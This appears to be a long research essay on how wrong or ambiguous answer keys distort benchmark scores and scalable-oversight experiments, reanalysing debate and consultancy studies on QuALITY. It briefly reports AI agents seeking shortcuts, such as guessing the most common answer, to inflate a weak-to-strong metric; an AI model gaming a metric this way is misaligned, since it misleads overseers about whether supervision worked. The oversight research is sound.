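Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics cases and chose different categories for 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 11 of the 24, the choice was between a benchmark error and a grader error, neither of which is the model's fault. In the other 13, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other the model. Even if all 13 had been model errors, at least 77 of the 98 failures would have had another cause. The AI-written preliminary review that everyone saw is a more serious concern, because it could have pushed both reviewers towards the same conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues found a wrong or unphysical reference answer in 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That is well below 86 in 202, but their count is narrower because it excludes questions with several defensible answers.

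CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, provides better evidence. Specialists reviewed every question, regardless of how the model had answered, and found 30 flawed. They repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same set of questions, under the same grader. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) explains that this design is stronger because a filtered set may differ from the original in content and difficulty, whereas a repaired question can be compared directly with its earlier version.

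The sixth benchmark, CritPt, contains 70 research-level challenges whose official answers are not public. Specialists audited 56 of them and worked out their own answers. GPT-5.6-Sol had an official score of 32.3% on the full set, but it scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges when its responses to the original questions were graded against the specialists' answers. After the specialists repaired 19 challenges and removed two, it scored 87.5%. Even if it had failed all 14 unaudited challenges, it would have scored 66% on the full set before the repairs, about twice the official figure. Most of the difference must therefore come from the answers and the grading, and the repaired wording accounts for about five points at most. The specialists could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves, so models may have influenced the new answers, as with HLE-Verified.

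### Repair as a test of ambiguity

The task in one CritPt challenge is to find the lowest energy of a small grid of interacting quantum spins, with the interaction strength set to 1. Physicists commonly write a particle's spin in two ways, which differ by a factor of two. The energy depends on products of two spins, so the answers differ by a factor of four. The specialist fixed the question by writing out the full energy formula, which left only one possible answer.

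To help tell an ambiguous question from a hard one, a tester can add the missing assumption, work out the answer again, and give the new version to the person or model that disagreed with the answer key. Min and colleagues collected similar edits for *AmbigQA*. If the person or model now gives the keyed answer, and the old answer was correct under the other assumption, the original question was ambiguous. If the disagreement persists and the reasoning contains a mistake, the failure was real.

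A question from CMT-Benchmark illustrates the test. It describes a chain of tiny magnets and asks which of four statements are true. The key listed the first and third, and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the first and second. The third statement was that a measure of how strongly two magnets are related vanishes as they get further apart. Taken literally, this is false, because an outside field tilts all the magnets the same way. It is true if one first subtracts the effect of that tilt. The reviser specified that version and restricted the second statement to the case without a field. On the repaired question, the model chose the first three statements, which matched the new key. It accepted the third statement only once the wording made it true, as a careful reader would. The original key had also been wrong to leave out the second statement, so the question had both ambiguous wording and a wrong key.

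Sometimes no added assumption can make the answer key correct. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio can't be either, but the recorded answer was −√2. The question's writer had set up the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the last step, and the model's answer, 2 − √2, was right.

The test can also identify repairs that went too far. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft the next words, which the larger one accepts or rejects. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks what share of the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was below 100%, because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently and rounding makes the results diverge. Zhai and colleagues classified this as incorrect and changed it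 to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. But an engineer who has run such a system could defend the original answer. Adding "assuming exact arithmetic" to the question would have supported the new answer, while adding "on real hardware" would have supported the old one. By this test the question looks ambiguous, and the revisers resolved it by choosing one interpretation.

Someone who repairs a question after seeing both answers can therefore influence the result, by choosing an assumption that favours one answer or by adding so much detail that a hard question becomes easy. Ansari and colleagues reduced the first risk by asking the reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. A researcher could go further by having one person write the repair without seeing the disputed answers, and then having another derive the result.

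Language models can't yet safely replace these people. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, three models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, after receiving a list of each question's flaws. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions.

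### Checking the answers marked right

Many of the questions that models fail are contested, so reviewing failures is an efficient way to find contested questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used unusual patterns in models' responses to choose questions for expert review, and up to 84% of the questions they flagged had problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose organisers sent a question back to its author whenever no model had solved it.

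An audit of failures finds errors well but gives a biased estimate of their effect on scores. It can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it misses cases where a model got credit for matching a wrong key. Guo measured the difference on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard. The best model's accuracy rose eight points, from 62.5% to 70.5%, when Guo accepted the relabelers' answers in addition to the original ones. When Guo accepted only the relabelers' answers, on the images where this was possible, accuracy rose one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model recovered 26% of its former errors but lost 13% of its former successes, because the objects it had named were not in the pictures.

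The bias is probably smaller in physics, where matching a wrong key often means reproducing someone else's mistaken formula. But in the four benchmarks where Ansari and colleagues reviewed only failures, nobody checked the 252 questions that the model had apparently answered correctly. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reviewed both the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly and questions that every model had answered correctly. It removed two of 380 questions and withheld another 19 for revision.

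Debate experiments need this second kind of check more than physics benchmarks do, because a judge choosing between only two options can easily match a wrong answer key. When that happens, the debater arguing for the false answer has won, but the experimenters will record the debate as a success for the protocol. Rereading only the verdicts marked wrong will not catch these cases.

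## How contested labels change a protocol's measured accuracy

For questions with two options, a short formula gives the net effect of wrong keys on a protocol's score. Let w be the share of questions with a wrong key and t the judge's accuracy on correctly keyed questions. If judges find the true answer equally often whether or not the key records it, then

measured accuracy = (1 − w)t + w(1 − t)

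The first term counts true answers on correctly keyed questions. The second counts mistakes on miskeyed questions, which the experimenters mark as correct.

Suppose judges find the true answer 85% of the time with debate and 75% of the time with consultancy, and 100 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. With debate, judges score 765 points on the 900 sound questions and 15 on the miskeyed ones, for a measured accuracy of 78%. With consultancy they score 675 and 25, or 70%. The true gap of ten points has become eight. In general,

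measured gap = (1 − 2w) × true gap

The 2 is there because a wrong key both takes away points that judges earned and awards points that they didn't.

Toss-up questions do half as much damage. If a share a of the questions have two equally good answers, judges match the key on half of those under any protocol, so

measured accuracy = (1 − a)t + a/2

With 100 toss-ups instead of 100 wrong keys, the two protocols would score 81.5% and 72.5%, a gap of nine points. In a dataset with both faults, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − 2w, where a is the fraction of toss-ups and w is the fraction of wrong keys.

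The same effect occurs in clinical trials, where assessors sometimes misjudge whether a patient has recovered. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, calculate the observed difference by multiplying the true difference by 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. If both rates are 15%, a treatment that helps an extra 20% of patients appears to help an extra 14%.

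The factor also depends on the number of options. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives it as 1 − cw/(c − 1) for c options, provided every wrong option is equally likely to be in the key. With 10% wrong keys, that is 0.87 for four options and 0.80 for two. When the key is wrong, a judge who picks a wrong answer from four options has a one-in-three chance of matching it, so fewer mistakes earn credit than with two options. Cutting questions down to two options therefore makes each remaining wrong key more harmful.

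### What noise costs in sample size

The number of sessions needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If 10% of keys are wrong, the gap shrinks to 0.8 of its true size, and a study needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many sessions.

That figure is right for judges who score close to 50%. It is higher for more accurate judges, because wrong keys also pull their scores towards 50%, where results vary more from one sample to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 85% and 75% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 250 sessions per protocol with clean keys and about 470 with 10% wrong keys, or 1.9 times as many. With 10% wrong keys and only 250 sessions per protocol, the chance of detecting the difference would fall to just over half.

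Errors elsewhere in a trial also increase the number of patients it needs. *Stroke aetiological classification reliability and effect on trial sample size* estimates that a trial of 392 patients would need 444 if doctors misclassified the cause of 5% of strokes, and 663 if they misclassified 20%.

A researcher who knows w can reverse the formula:

t = (measured accuracy − w) / (1 − 2w)

*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) applies this kind of correction to results from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). The trial's questionnaire correctly identified 97% of men with normal erectile function and 88% of men without it. According to the uncorrected scores, 48% of men on the drug and 14% on placebo had normal function after 12 weeks. The corrected figures were 43% and 2%. The difference between the groups rose only from 34 to 41 percentage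 points, but the ratio rose from about 3.5 to almost 19.

Wrong answer keys distort ratios just as much in oversight research. If judges reach 95% accuracy with debate and 90% with consultancy, debate halves the error rate from 10% to 5%. But if 10% of the answer keys are wrong, the measured error rates are 14% with debate and 18% with consultancy, so debate appears to reduce errors by only about a fifth.

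The correction can also give impossible results. On a second, less accurate measure from the same trial, Cappelleri and Chambers calculated that 116.5 of 112 men had responded to the drug. If judges score 92% and a researcher assumes that 10% of keys are wrong, the corrected accuracy is 102.5%. Either the sample was lucky, or fewer keys are wrong than the researcher assumed, or judges agreed with wrong keys more often than their general accuracy would predict, as could happen if they had learned to anticipate the question writer's mistakes.

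### Three claims of failure

A paper with negative results about a protocol may claim that judges' accuracy is low, that the protocol does not beat its baseline, or that it makes judges less accurate. Contested labels affect these claims very differently.

Label noise alone can lower measured accuracy. A judge who always finds the true answer will score 90% if a tenth of the keys are wrong, and 85% if another tenth of the questions are toss-ups. Label noise can also make a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. A judge who is 95% sure and right 95% of the time will match only about 86% of the keys when 10% are wrong. Zhai and colleagues likewise argue that models' apparent miscalibration may come from the benchmark.

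The claim that a protocol failed to beat its baseline usually means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. Label noise can easily cause this by making a real advantage too small for the study to detect. It can't shrink the expected advantage to exactly zero unless half of the answer keys are wrong, at which point the key contains no information. A confidence interval is more informative than the claim alone. If the interval runs from −3 to +11 points, the data are compatible with a substantial benefit, and the interval still measures the advantage after noise has shrunk it.

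This claim also depends on the choice of baseline, whether or not the labels are correct. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe a judge who believes whatever answer a model freely chooses to defend. In their trial on school mathematics, the model chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be hard to beat on accuracy despite providing no oversight. They prefer to compare the judge's belief in an expert arguing for the true answer with the judge's belief in the same expert arguing for the false one. If the judge's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. A wrong key reverses the sign of this measure, so the average is again multiplied by 1 − 2w, and 10% wrong keys reduce it to 0.23.

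The third claim is the most serious. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, reports that debate lowered the accuracy of some model judges. If the label noise is unrelated to the protocol and w is below one half, then on average the noise cannot make a helpful or neutral protocol look harmful, and it would make real harm look smaller than it is.

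A small study can still rank two protocols in the wrong order by chance, and wrong answer keys make this more likely. With 100 sessions per protocol and true accuracies of 85% and 75%, the worse protocol scores higher about 4% of the time if all the keys are correct and about 10% of the time if 10% of them are wrong.

### When the noise depends on the protocol

These reassurances depend on the noise being unrelated to what is being compared. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* calls it a "common misconception" that measurement errors always push an estimate towards no effect, even when they are equally frequent in every group. Toner and Storkey prove that only one kind of noise guarantees, for every dataset and every set of classifiers, that the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on the clean ones. Under that kind of noise, all wrong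 labels are equally likely, regardless of the item, and the true label remains more likely than any wrong one.

Other kinds of label noise can mislead in some cases but not others. When Toner and Storkey switched 42% of labels in a fixed pattern and used the noisy scores to choose the size of a decision tree, the tree they chose was 18% less accurate than the best available. But when they used noisy scores to decide when to stop training neural networks, the results were about as good as with clean labels in 93% of settings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that, in image datasets with naturally occurring errors, the ranking of two models can change as mislabeled images become more common.

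In a debate experiment, the noise from contested labels can depend on the protocol because debaters expose ambiguities. Suppose that 10% of questions have a second defensible answer that few people notice at first. Unaided judges choose the keyed answer on 80% of these questions, as they do on clear ones. Debate makes both readings plain, so judges split evenly between the two answers on the ambiguous questions, while their accuracy on the clear questions rises to 82%. Measured accuracy falls from 80% to 78.8%, so debate appears to have made the judges worse even though it improved their understanding of both kinds of question.

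Wrong answer keys can do the same if they occur on the questions where debate helps most, which is plausible when a key records a common misconception. For example, if debate leaves judges at 80% accuracy on 900 correctly keyed questions but raises the share who find the true answer on 100 miskeyed questions from 50% to 90%, the measured score drops from 77% to 73%.

Judges who learn to guess the writer's intention create the opposite error. Michael and colleagues showed participants the keyed answer after every session, which helped judges learn from their mistakes but also gave them practice at predicting the key. If a tenth of the questions are toss-ups, and judges match the key on 70% of them in one condition and 50% in another, the first condition scores two points higher without any better oversight. The order of data collection can therefore matter. They began collecting debates in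 February 2023 but only developed consultancy in June, so judges could have had more practice when they judged consultancies. Any such advantage would have made debate's lead look smaller.

Comparisons between studies are even riskier, since each study filters its questions differently. If two protocols both have a true accuracy of 85%, the one tested on a dataset with 5% wrong keys will score 81.5%, and the one tested on a dataset with 15% wrong keys will score 74.5%. Within a study, researchers can avoid this by using the same questions for every protocol or by assigning questions at random.

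Results for the hardest questions alone can also be misleading, because a strict screen can leave a subset where most keys are wrong, as happened with the images that every classifier missed. If 60% of the keys in a subset are wrong, 1 − 2w is negative. A protocol with 85% true accuracy then scores 43%, lower than the 45% scored by a protocol with 75% true accuracy.

### The share of the gap recovered

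Instead of a single accuracy figure, researchers often report how far a protocol moved the judge from the baseline towards the ceiling:

gap recovered = (accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels, used its imperfect answers to train a large model, and compared the large model with a copy trained directly on the correct labels. The measure is the share of the gap between the small model's score (the baseline) and the copy's score (the ceiling) that the large model recovered. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to be confident in its own answers.

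The measure is now a target for automated research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat preferences, while a team of AI agents recovered 0.97 within five days.

The natural baseline for an oversight protocol is an unaided judge, and the natural ceiling is a fully informed judge, with both scored against the same key. Under the simple noise model, wrong keys and toss-ups don't change the share of this gap that the protocol recovers, because they shrink the protocol's gain and the full gap by the same factor. Suppose the true accuracies are 60% unaided, 85% with the protocol and 100% when fully informed, so the protocol recovers 0.63 of the gap. With 10% wrong keys, the measured accuracies are 58%, 78% and 90%, and the share is still 0.63. A researcher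 who assumed a ceiling of 100% would get 0.48.

The cancellation only helps if the ceiling is accurate, and the measure is very sensitive to it when the protocol has little room to improve on the baseline:

| Assumed ceiling | Gap recovered, from 58% to 78% | Gap recovered, from 80% to 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 85% | 0.74 | 0.80 |

In the right-hand column, a protocol that gains four points looks nearly useless or nearly perfect depending on an estimate that few studies measure directly. If the baseline is above the ceiling, the fraction is meaningless, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves such results blank. A ceiling of 90% measured on 100 questions also has a margin of sampling error of about six points either way, which could move the 0.63 anywhere from 0.53 to 0.77.

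A model trained on the answer key also sets a different ceiling from an informed person, because it can learn the writers' habits, including their predictable mistakes, and so score higher than someone who knows the truth. Wen and colleagues found that their agents looked for such shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for instance, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. Recovering a large share of the gap therefore doesn't prove that the supervision worked.

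### Checks a study can run

The most useful check is to measure the ceiling, which is the accuracy people reach on the same questions, with the same two options, when they have the full source text or the relevant expertise. Researchers shouldn't reuse a score from the original dataset if they have since filtered the questions or removed options. The informed judges should get practice at predicting the answer key only if the ordinary judges get it too.

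Before any debate takes place, the same people can rate how clear every item is by saying whether each of the two answers is defensible. That way, their ratings can't be influenced by which protocol failed on which question.

Reviewing verdicts after the experiment is also worthwhile, but reviewers need to examine those marked right as well as those marked wrong. Kahan and colleagues compared trials in which central assessors reviewed every outcome with trials in which they reviewed only suspected events, and found that the partial review usually increased bias. In an oversight study, suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong and a useless protocol leaves judges at 50% accuracy. If reviewers examine only the verdicts marked wrong and correct every marking error they find, measured accuracy rises to 55%, because verdicts wrongly marked right still count as correct. If they examine all the verdicts,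 it stays at 50%.

The reviewers should see the source and both answers without knowing which answer the key records, which the judge chose or which protocol the judge used. Otherwise, they may be more generous to the protocol they hope will succeed. If two protocols each score 80%, and reviewers excuse 30% of one protocol's failures but 10% of the other's, the scores become 86% and 82%. If the reviewers can check only a random sample, they should draw it from both right and wrong verdicts and weight the results accordingly.

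Extra reviewers, like extra models on a panel, help only if they make different mistakes. Kahan and colleagues found little benefit in going beyond three.

After identifying the contested items, researchers can report results with and without them. When comparing two protocols, the change in the accuracy gap between them is more informative than any rise in their scores. If removing the contested items widens the gap by roughly the amount the formula predicts, the label noise was probably unrelated to the protocol. If removing them reverses the gap, those items determined which protocol scored higher.

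Scores on the contested items can help show whether judges follow the evidence. Judges who do should match the key on about half of the toss-ups, and on miskeyed questions they should match it only as often as they make mistakes elsewhere. If they match it on 75% of the toss-ups, they have probably learned to predict which answer the question writer chose.

Judges can also report a problem if they are allowed to abstain. Suppose a judge earns one point for matching the key, nothing for missing it and 0.6 for abstaining. The judge should answer only when more than 60% sure. An engineer who realises that both answers to the fatigue question are correct no longer has to guess. However, a judge who is merely confused will also abstain, so the form should distinguish "both answers are defensible" from "I can't tell". Researchers also need to report how often judges abstained under each protocol,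 since a protocol could reach high accuracy by leaving judges too uncertain to answer difficult questions.

Finally, researchers can have several judges consider the same question. Different judges seldom make the same careless mistake, but every judge who finds the true answer will disagree with a wrong key. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and judges find the true answer 85% of the time. When one judge disagrees with the key, the chance that the key is wrong is 23%. When three independent judges all disagree with it, the chance is 91%, and with five it is 99.7%.

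Toss-ups are harder to catch this way. All five judges will miss the key on only one toss-up in 32, and most of the rest will produce a split vote, much like a difficult question. Some clear questions also mislead nearly everyone. If these make up another 5% of questions and judges get them right only 20% of the time, the key is wrong in just 57% of the cases where all five judges miss it. The remaining cases are oversight failures, and probably the most important ones in the study, so someone with full information has to read a question that every judge missed before a researcher discards it.

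The calculation also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If five judges read the same transcript and the honest debater overlooked the decisive passage, the omission affects all five verdicts, so each judge should ideally get a new debate with different debaters. Judges should also vote before talking to each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, minorities on panels of similar AI judges switched to the majority's answer more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong.

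Five verdicts on one question provide less information about a protocol than single verdicts on five questions. If the correlation between verdicts on the same question is 0.3, five verdicts are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones by the formula Kohli used for panels of models. A study with a fixed budget could collect single verdicts on most questions and repeated verdicts only on a random subset, chosen before anyone knows which verdicts match the key.

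## Debates about stories: how much of the error came from the questions

Many debate studies use QuALITY, although *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes its reading task as not particularly complex. Four of these studies give enough detail to estimate how much of the measured failure came from the questions. Two found that arguments did not help judges, and two found that debate helped, though judges still disagreed with the answer key in 12% to 16% of debates.

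The noise formulas can be combined into a convenient rule for these estimates. If a share a of the questions are toss-ups and a share w have wrong keys, the ceiling is 1 − w − a/2, and the gap between two protocols shrinks to 1 − a − 2w of its true size. Therefore

measured gap = (2 × ceiling − 1) × true gap

A researcher who knows the ceiling can correct a measured gap without knowing which fault the questions have. With a ceiling of 92.5%, for example, measured gaps are 85% of their true size.

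### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

For their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to write the arguments. Each argument defended one of two answers in at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and slightly worse when they saw both.

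The questions came from a draft of QuALITY. After the writers had finished, Parrish and colleagues used the dataset's validation records to remove ambiguous questions, about 6% of those the writers had worked on. That left about 1,470 questions, with three judges for each question in each condition.

One possible explanation was that neither side had responded to the other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They kept the better-performing half of the 32 judges in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. All the judges could consult the story and the quotations, but only some saw the arguments. Judges could also abstain, which paid more on average than answering if they were less than 60% sure.

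Judges chose the keyed answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals as well. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained far more often, and when they answered, they were right about 82% to 83% of the time with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

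### Could ambiguity have hidden a benefit?

Both experiments used the same questions with and without arguments, so faults that affected both conditions equally could shrink a benefit but not remove it. Even if faulty questions had capped accuracy at 85%, a true benefit of ten points would have appeared as seven. The single-turn experiment would have clearly shown a benefit that large, because it had about 4,400 judgments per condition, enough to measure a difference to within roughly two points if the judgments were independent.

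However, arguments could also expose ambiguities that judges would otherwise have missed. Parrish and colleagues looked for something like this when they reread the arguments for four stories. On some questions, one answer was clearly right and the other clearly false, which put the writer defending the false one at a strong disadvantage. The two sides were more evenly matched on questions that asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and several of the researchers thought these questions might be "truly debatable". They suspected such questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult setting for debate.

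Suppose arguments raise accuracy by ten points on clear questions but lower it from 75% to 50% on ambiguous ones by making both answers look equally good. About 34% of the questions would have to be ambiguous to produce a net loss of two points. If the benefit on clear questions were only five points, the same loss would require 23%. When fresh readers checked QuALITY's HARD questions, the majority disagreed with the answer key on only 11%. If 11% of the questions were ambiguous, a net loss of two points would mean that arguments raised accuracy on clear questions by less than one point.

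Comparing accuracy across types of distractor provides another check. Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately for wrong options that qualified because timed readers picked them, because untimed readers chose them as the best distractor, or for both reasons. A reader with 45 seconds may pick a wrong option only because they missed a passage. An option that could be defended as correct is more likely to stand out to people who have read the whole story.

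| How the wrong option qualified | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Named by untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Adding arguments lowered scores by 4.6 points when only untimed readers had picked out the option and by 2.8 points when it had only fooled timed readers. We would expect a difference in this direction if arguments exposed ambiguity. But the loss was smallest, at 1.6 points, for options that met both conditions, and differences of this size could easily be chance. Arguments also didn't help in the top row, where defensible rivals should be rarest.

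### The quotations had already done the work

The choice of baseline explains these results better than ambiguity does. Judges without arguments still saw the quotations both sides had selected, so they had much of what a debate provides. In the single-turn experiment, quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points compared with the story alone, while quotations and arguments together raised it by 1 to 5 points. A researcher who used the story alone as the baseline could have reported a modest benefit from debate with the same data. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies a different task, compares debate both with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the proposed answer. Using two baselines makes it easier to see which part of a protocol helps.

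Later experiments on QuALITY also found that evidence helped more than argument. Khan and colleagues tested a version of debate in which AI debaters could quote the story but not comment on it. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments gave the debater defending the false answer more ways to mislead. The questions had passed the unanimity filter and a strict clarity check, so ambiguity probably did not produce this result.

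Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate and tested them on 433 HARD questions. The judge, also a language model, was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% when it read the cases of two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% with a single consultant. Hearing both sides therefore helped much more than rebuttal did. These questions had not passed a unanimity filter, so some of the answer keys may be contested. But if the ceiling was 89%, as the fresh readers' score suggests, debate's advantage over two separate consultants would grow only from 2 points to 2.6.

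The negative result in the two-turn experiment therefore seems real, but it is narrower than the title suggests. Written arguments and rebuttals did not help judges who could search the story and already had the best quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the story, so the judges had to depend on the debaters. They also let judges ask questions and continue each debate until they were satisfied. Hiding the story probably mattered more than letting judges ask questions, since Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not judges could interact with the debaters.

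### Twelve bad questions or three

Michael and colleagues calculated their ceiling from a form that debaters filled in after each session. The debaters had read the story, and they rated the keyed answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right), where 3 meant that the two answers were equally defensible. They gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. Suppose an informed judge would match the key on half of the questions rated 3 and on none of those rated 1 or 2. The ceiling is then

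100% − 10%/2 − 3% = 92%

Michael and colleagues give the figure as about 92.5%, and the difference is probably due to rounding. At that rate, even an informed judge would have disagreed with the answer key in about 12 of the 154 human debates. The actual judges disagreed with it in about 24, so faulty questions could account for about half of the errors.

The researchers also read the debates that judges got wrong and noted the causes. They tagged only three of these debates (13%) as involving a bad question.

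Part of the discrepancy comes from how the categories were defined. The researchers used the "bad question" tag when a question had a false premise or its keyed answer was plainly wrong. Ratings of 1 or 2 describe roughly the same problem and correspond to about five debates, close to the three that were tagged. Most of the 12 expected misses come from questions rated 3, which were arguable but not plainly wrong. The researchers may have given some of those other tags. They tagged four errors as a judge misreading the question, two as a dispute over slight differences in meaning and one as an answer that was only implicit in the story. If all of these were due to ambiguity, and no debate had more than one of the tags, the total would be ten.

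The ratings may also exaggerate the problem. They came from debaters who had just spent a session defending one of the answers. A debater who had argued for the distractor, and perhaps come to believe it, might call a sound question arguable. The honest debater might have the opposite bias, especially after seeing the official answer. Without ratings from readers who had not taken part, we can't tell which bias was larger.

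### Guessing the right wrong answer

The calculation also assumes that judges follow the evidence, but these judges were told to predict the answer key, which they can sometimes do even when a question is contested.

In one debate, the judge had to decide what two groups of doctors, the Red and the Green, specialised in. In the story they practise medicine and surgery, but the only answer choices were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The debater assigned to "Blood, Brain" immediately pointed out that both were wrong, quoted the passage that proved it, and then tried to work out what the writer might have been thinking. The opponent falsely claimed that the doctors had no specialties. The judge, who admitted to deep confusion, put 60% on "Unknown", which was the answer marked correct.

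The experimenters therefore recorded a correct verdict, although the debater who told the truth about the story lost. Michael and colleagues present the question as an example of noise that lowers the accuracy ceiling, but in this debate the noise raised the measured accuracy.

Judges often seem to have matched the answer key even when it was contested. The debaters' ratings imply that about 20 debates were on contested questions. If the three errors tagged as bad questions were the only misses among them, judges matched the key in 85% of these debates, about the same as in the rest. The two best judges also got all 36 of their debates right. If the ceiling had been 92.5% for every judge, even a perfectly informed pair would have had only a 6% chance of doing this. We should expect some luck because these two were picked for their high scores, but their record still suggests that the practical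 ceiling was higher.

Repeated debates on the same question provide weaker evidence. If a key is wrong, judges who follow the evidence should be marked wrong every time. Michael and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if it matched the key and 0 if it did not. The variance of these scores was 0.13 across all human debates and 0.15 among debates on the same question. If wrong keys had caused half of the errors, the variance within questions would have been about 0.07. However, more than half of the questions had only one debate, and this test can't detect toss-ups, because repeated verdicts on those would vary anyway.

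So between 3 and 12 of the 24 errors came from the questions, and the evidence favours the lower half of that range. The practical ceiling for judges trying to predict the answer key is therefore probably above 92.5%.

### Recomputing the gap recovered

The choice of ceiling changes how successful debate looks. If the questions caused only three misses in 154 debates, the practical ceiling was about 98%. The baseline is also uncertain, because judges usually began close to 50%, but the unaided judges in the study by Khan and colleagues scored 60% on different questions.

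| Ceiling | Debate, from 50% | Consultancy, from 50% | Debate, from 60% | Consultancy, from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 98% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 92.5% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Debate recovered 60% to 80% of the gap, depending on these choices. Consultancy recovered 35% to 56%.

A ceiling of 92.5% would also mean that debate's measured ten-point advantage over consultancy was really about 12 points, so faulty questions do little to undermine the main finding. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from about zero to 21 points. The result was still barely significant when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.049).

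The study also found no advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The questions are unlikely to explain this result, since they came from the same source. With so few sessions, though, debate could have been anywhere from 15 points worse than consultancy to 10 points better.

GPT-4's weakness as a debater is a more plausible reason for the lack of a difference. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated the same quotations. It was also bad at defending false answers, which made consultancy easier for judges. They were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

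### An arguable question and a real failure

Estimates like these assign each error to either the question or the protocol, but an error can have both causes. In one of the stories, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cuban agents, and the question asks why. The answer in the key is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." He later leaves their invoice in a stolen car, and the police arrest them. A careful reader could conclude that he wanted both.

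In the human debate, the honest debater quoted the passage about the invoice in the car, and the judge finished 99% sure of the keyed answer. In the human consultancy, the consultant argued for the distractor over many rounds. The judge asked for evidence supporting the other answer, asked what Pashkov really intended, and asked for the beginning and end of the story. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested but never revealed that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge finally gave the distractor a 60% probability.

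Even someone who considers the question ambiguous should count this as an oversight failure, because the judge never saw the passage that supports the keyed answer. A judge with all the evidence might still have chosen the distractor, but for a different reason. When reviewers decide whether to excuse an error, they therefore need to check both whether the question was arguable and whether the judge had learned enough to see why it was.

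### Stricter filters and pooled votes

Khan and colleagues filtered their questions more strictly, so the questions should contain fewer faults. Human judges chose the keyed answer 88% of the time when AI models debated and 78% of the time with an AI consultant. In the main test, 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The judges received no feedback on their answers after the initial training, so they had less opportunity to learn the question writers' habits than the judges in the earlier human debates did.

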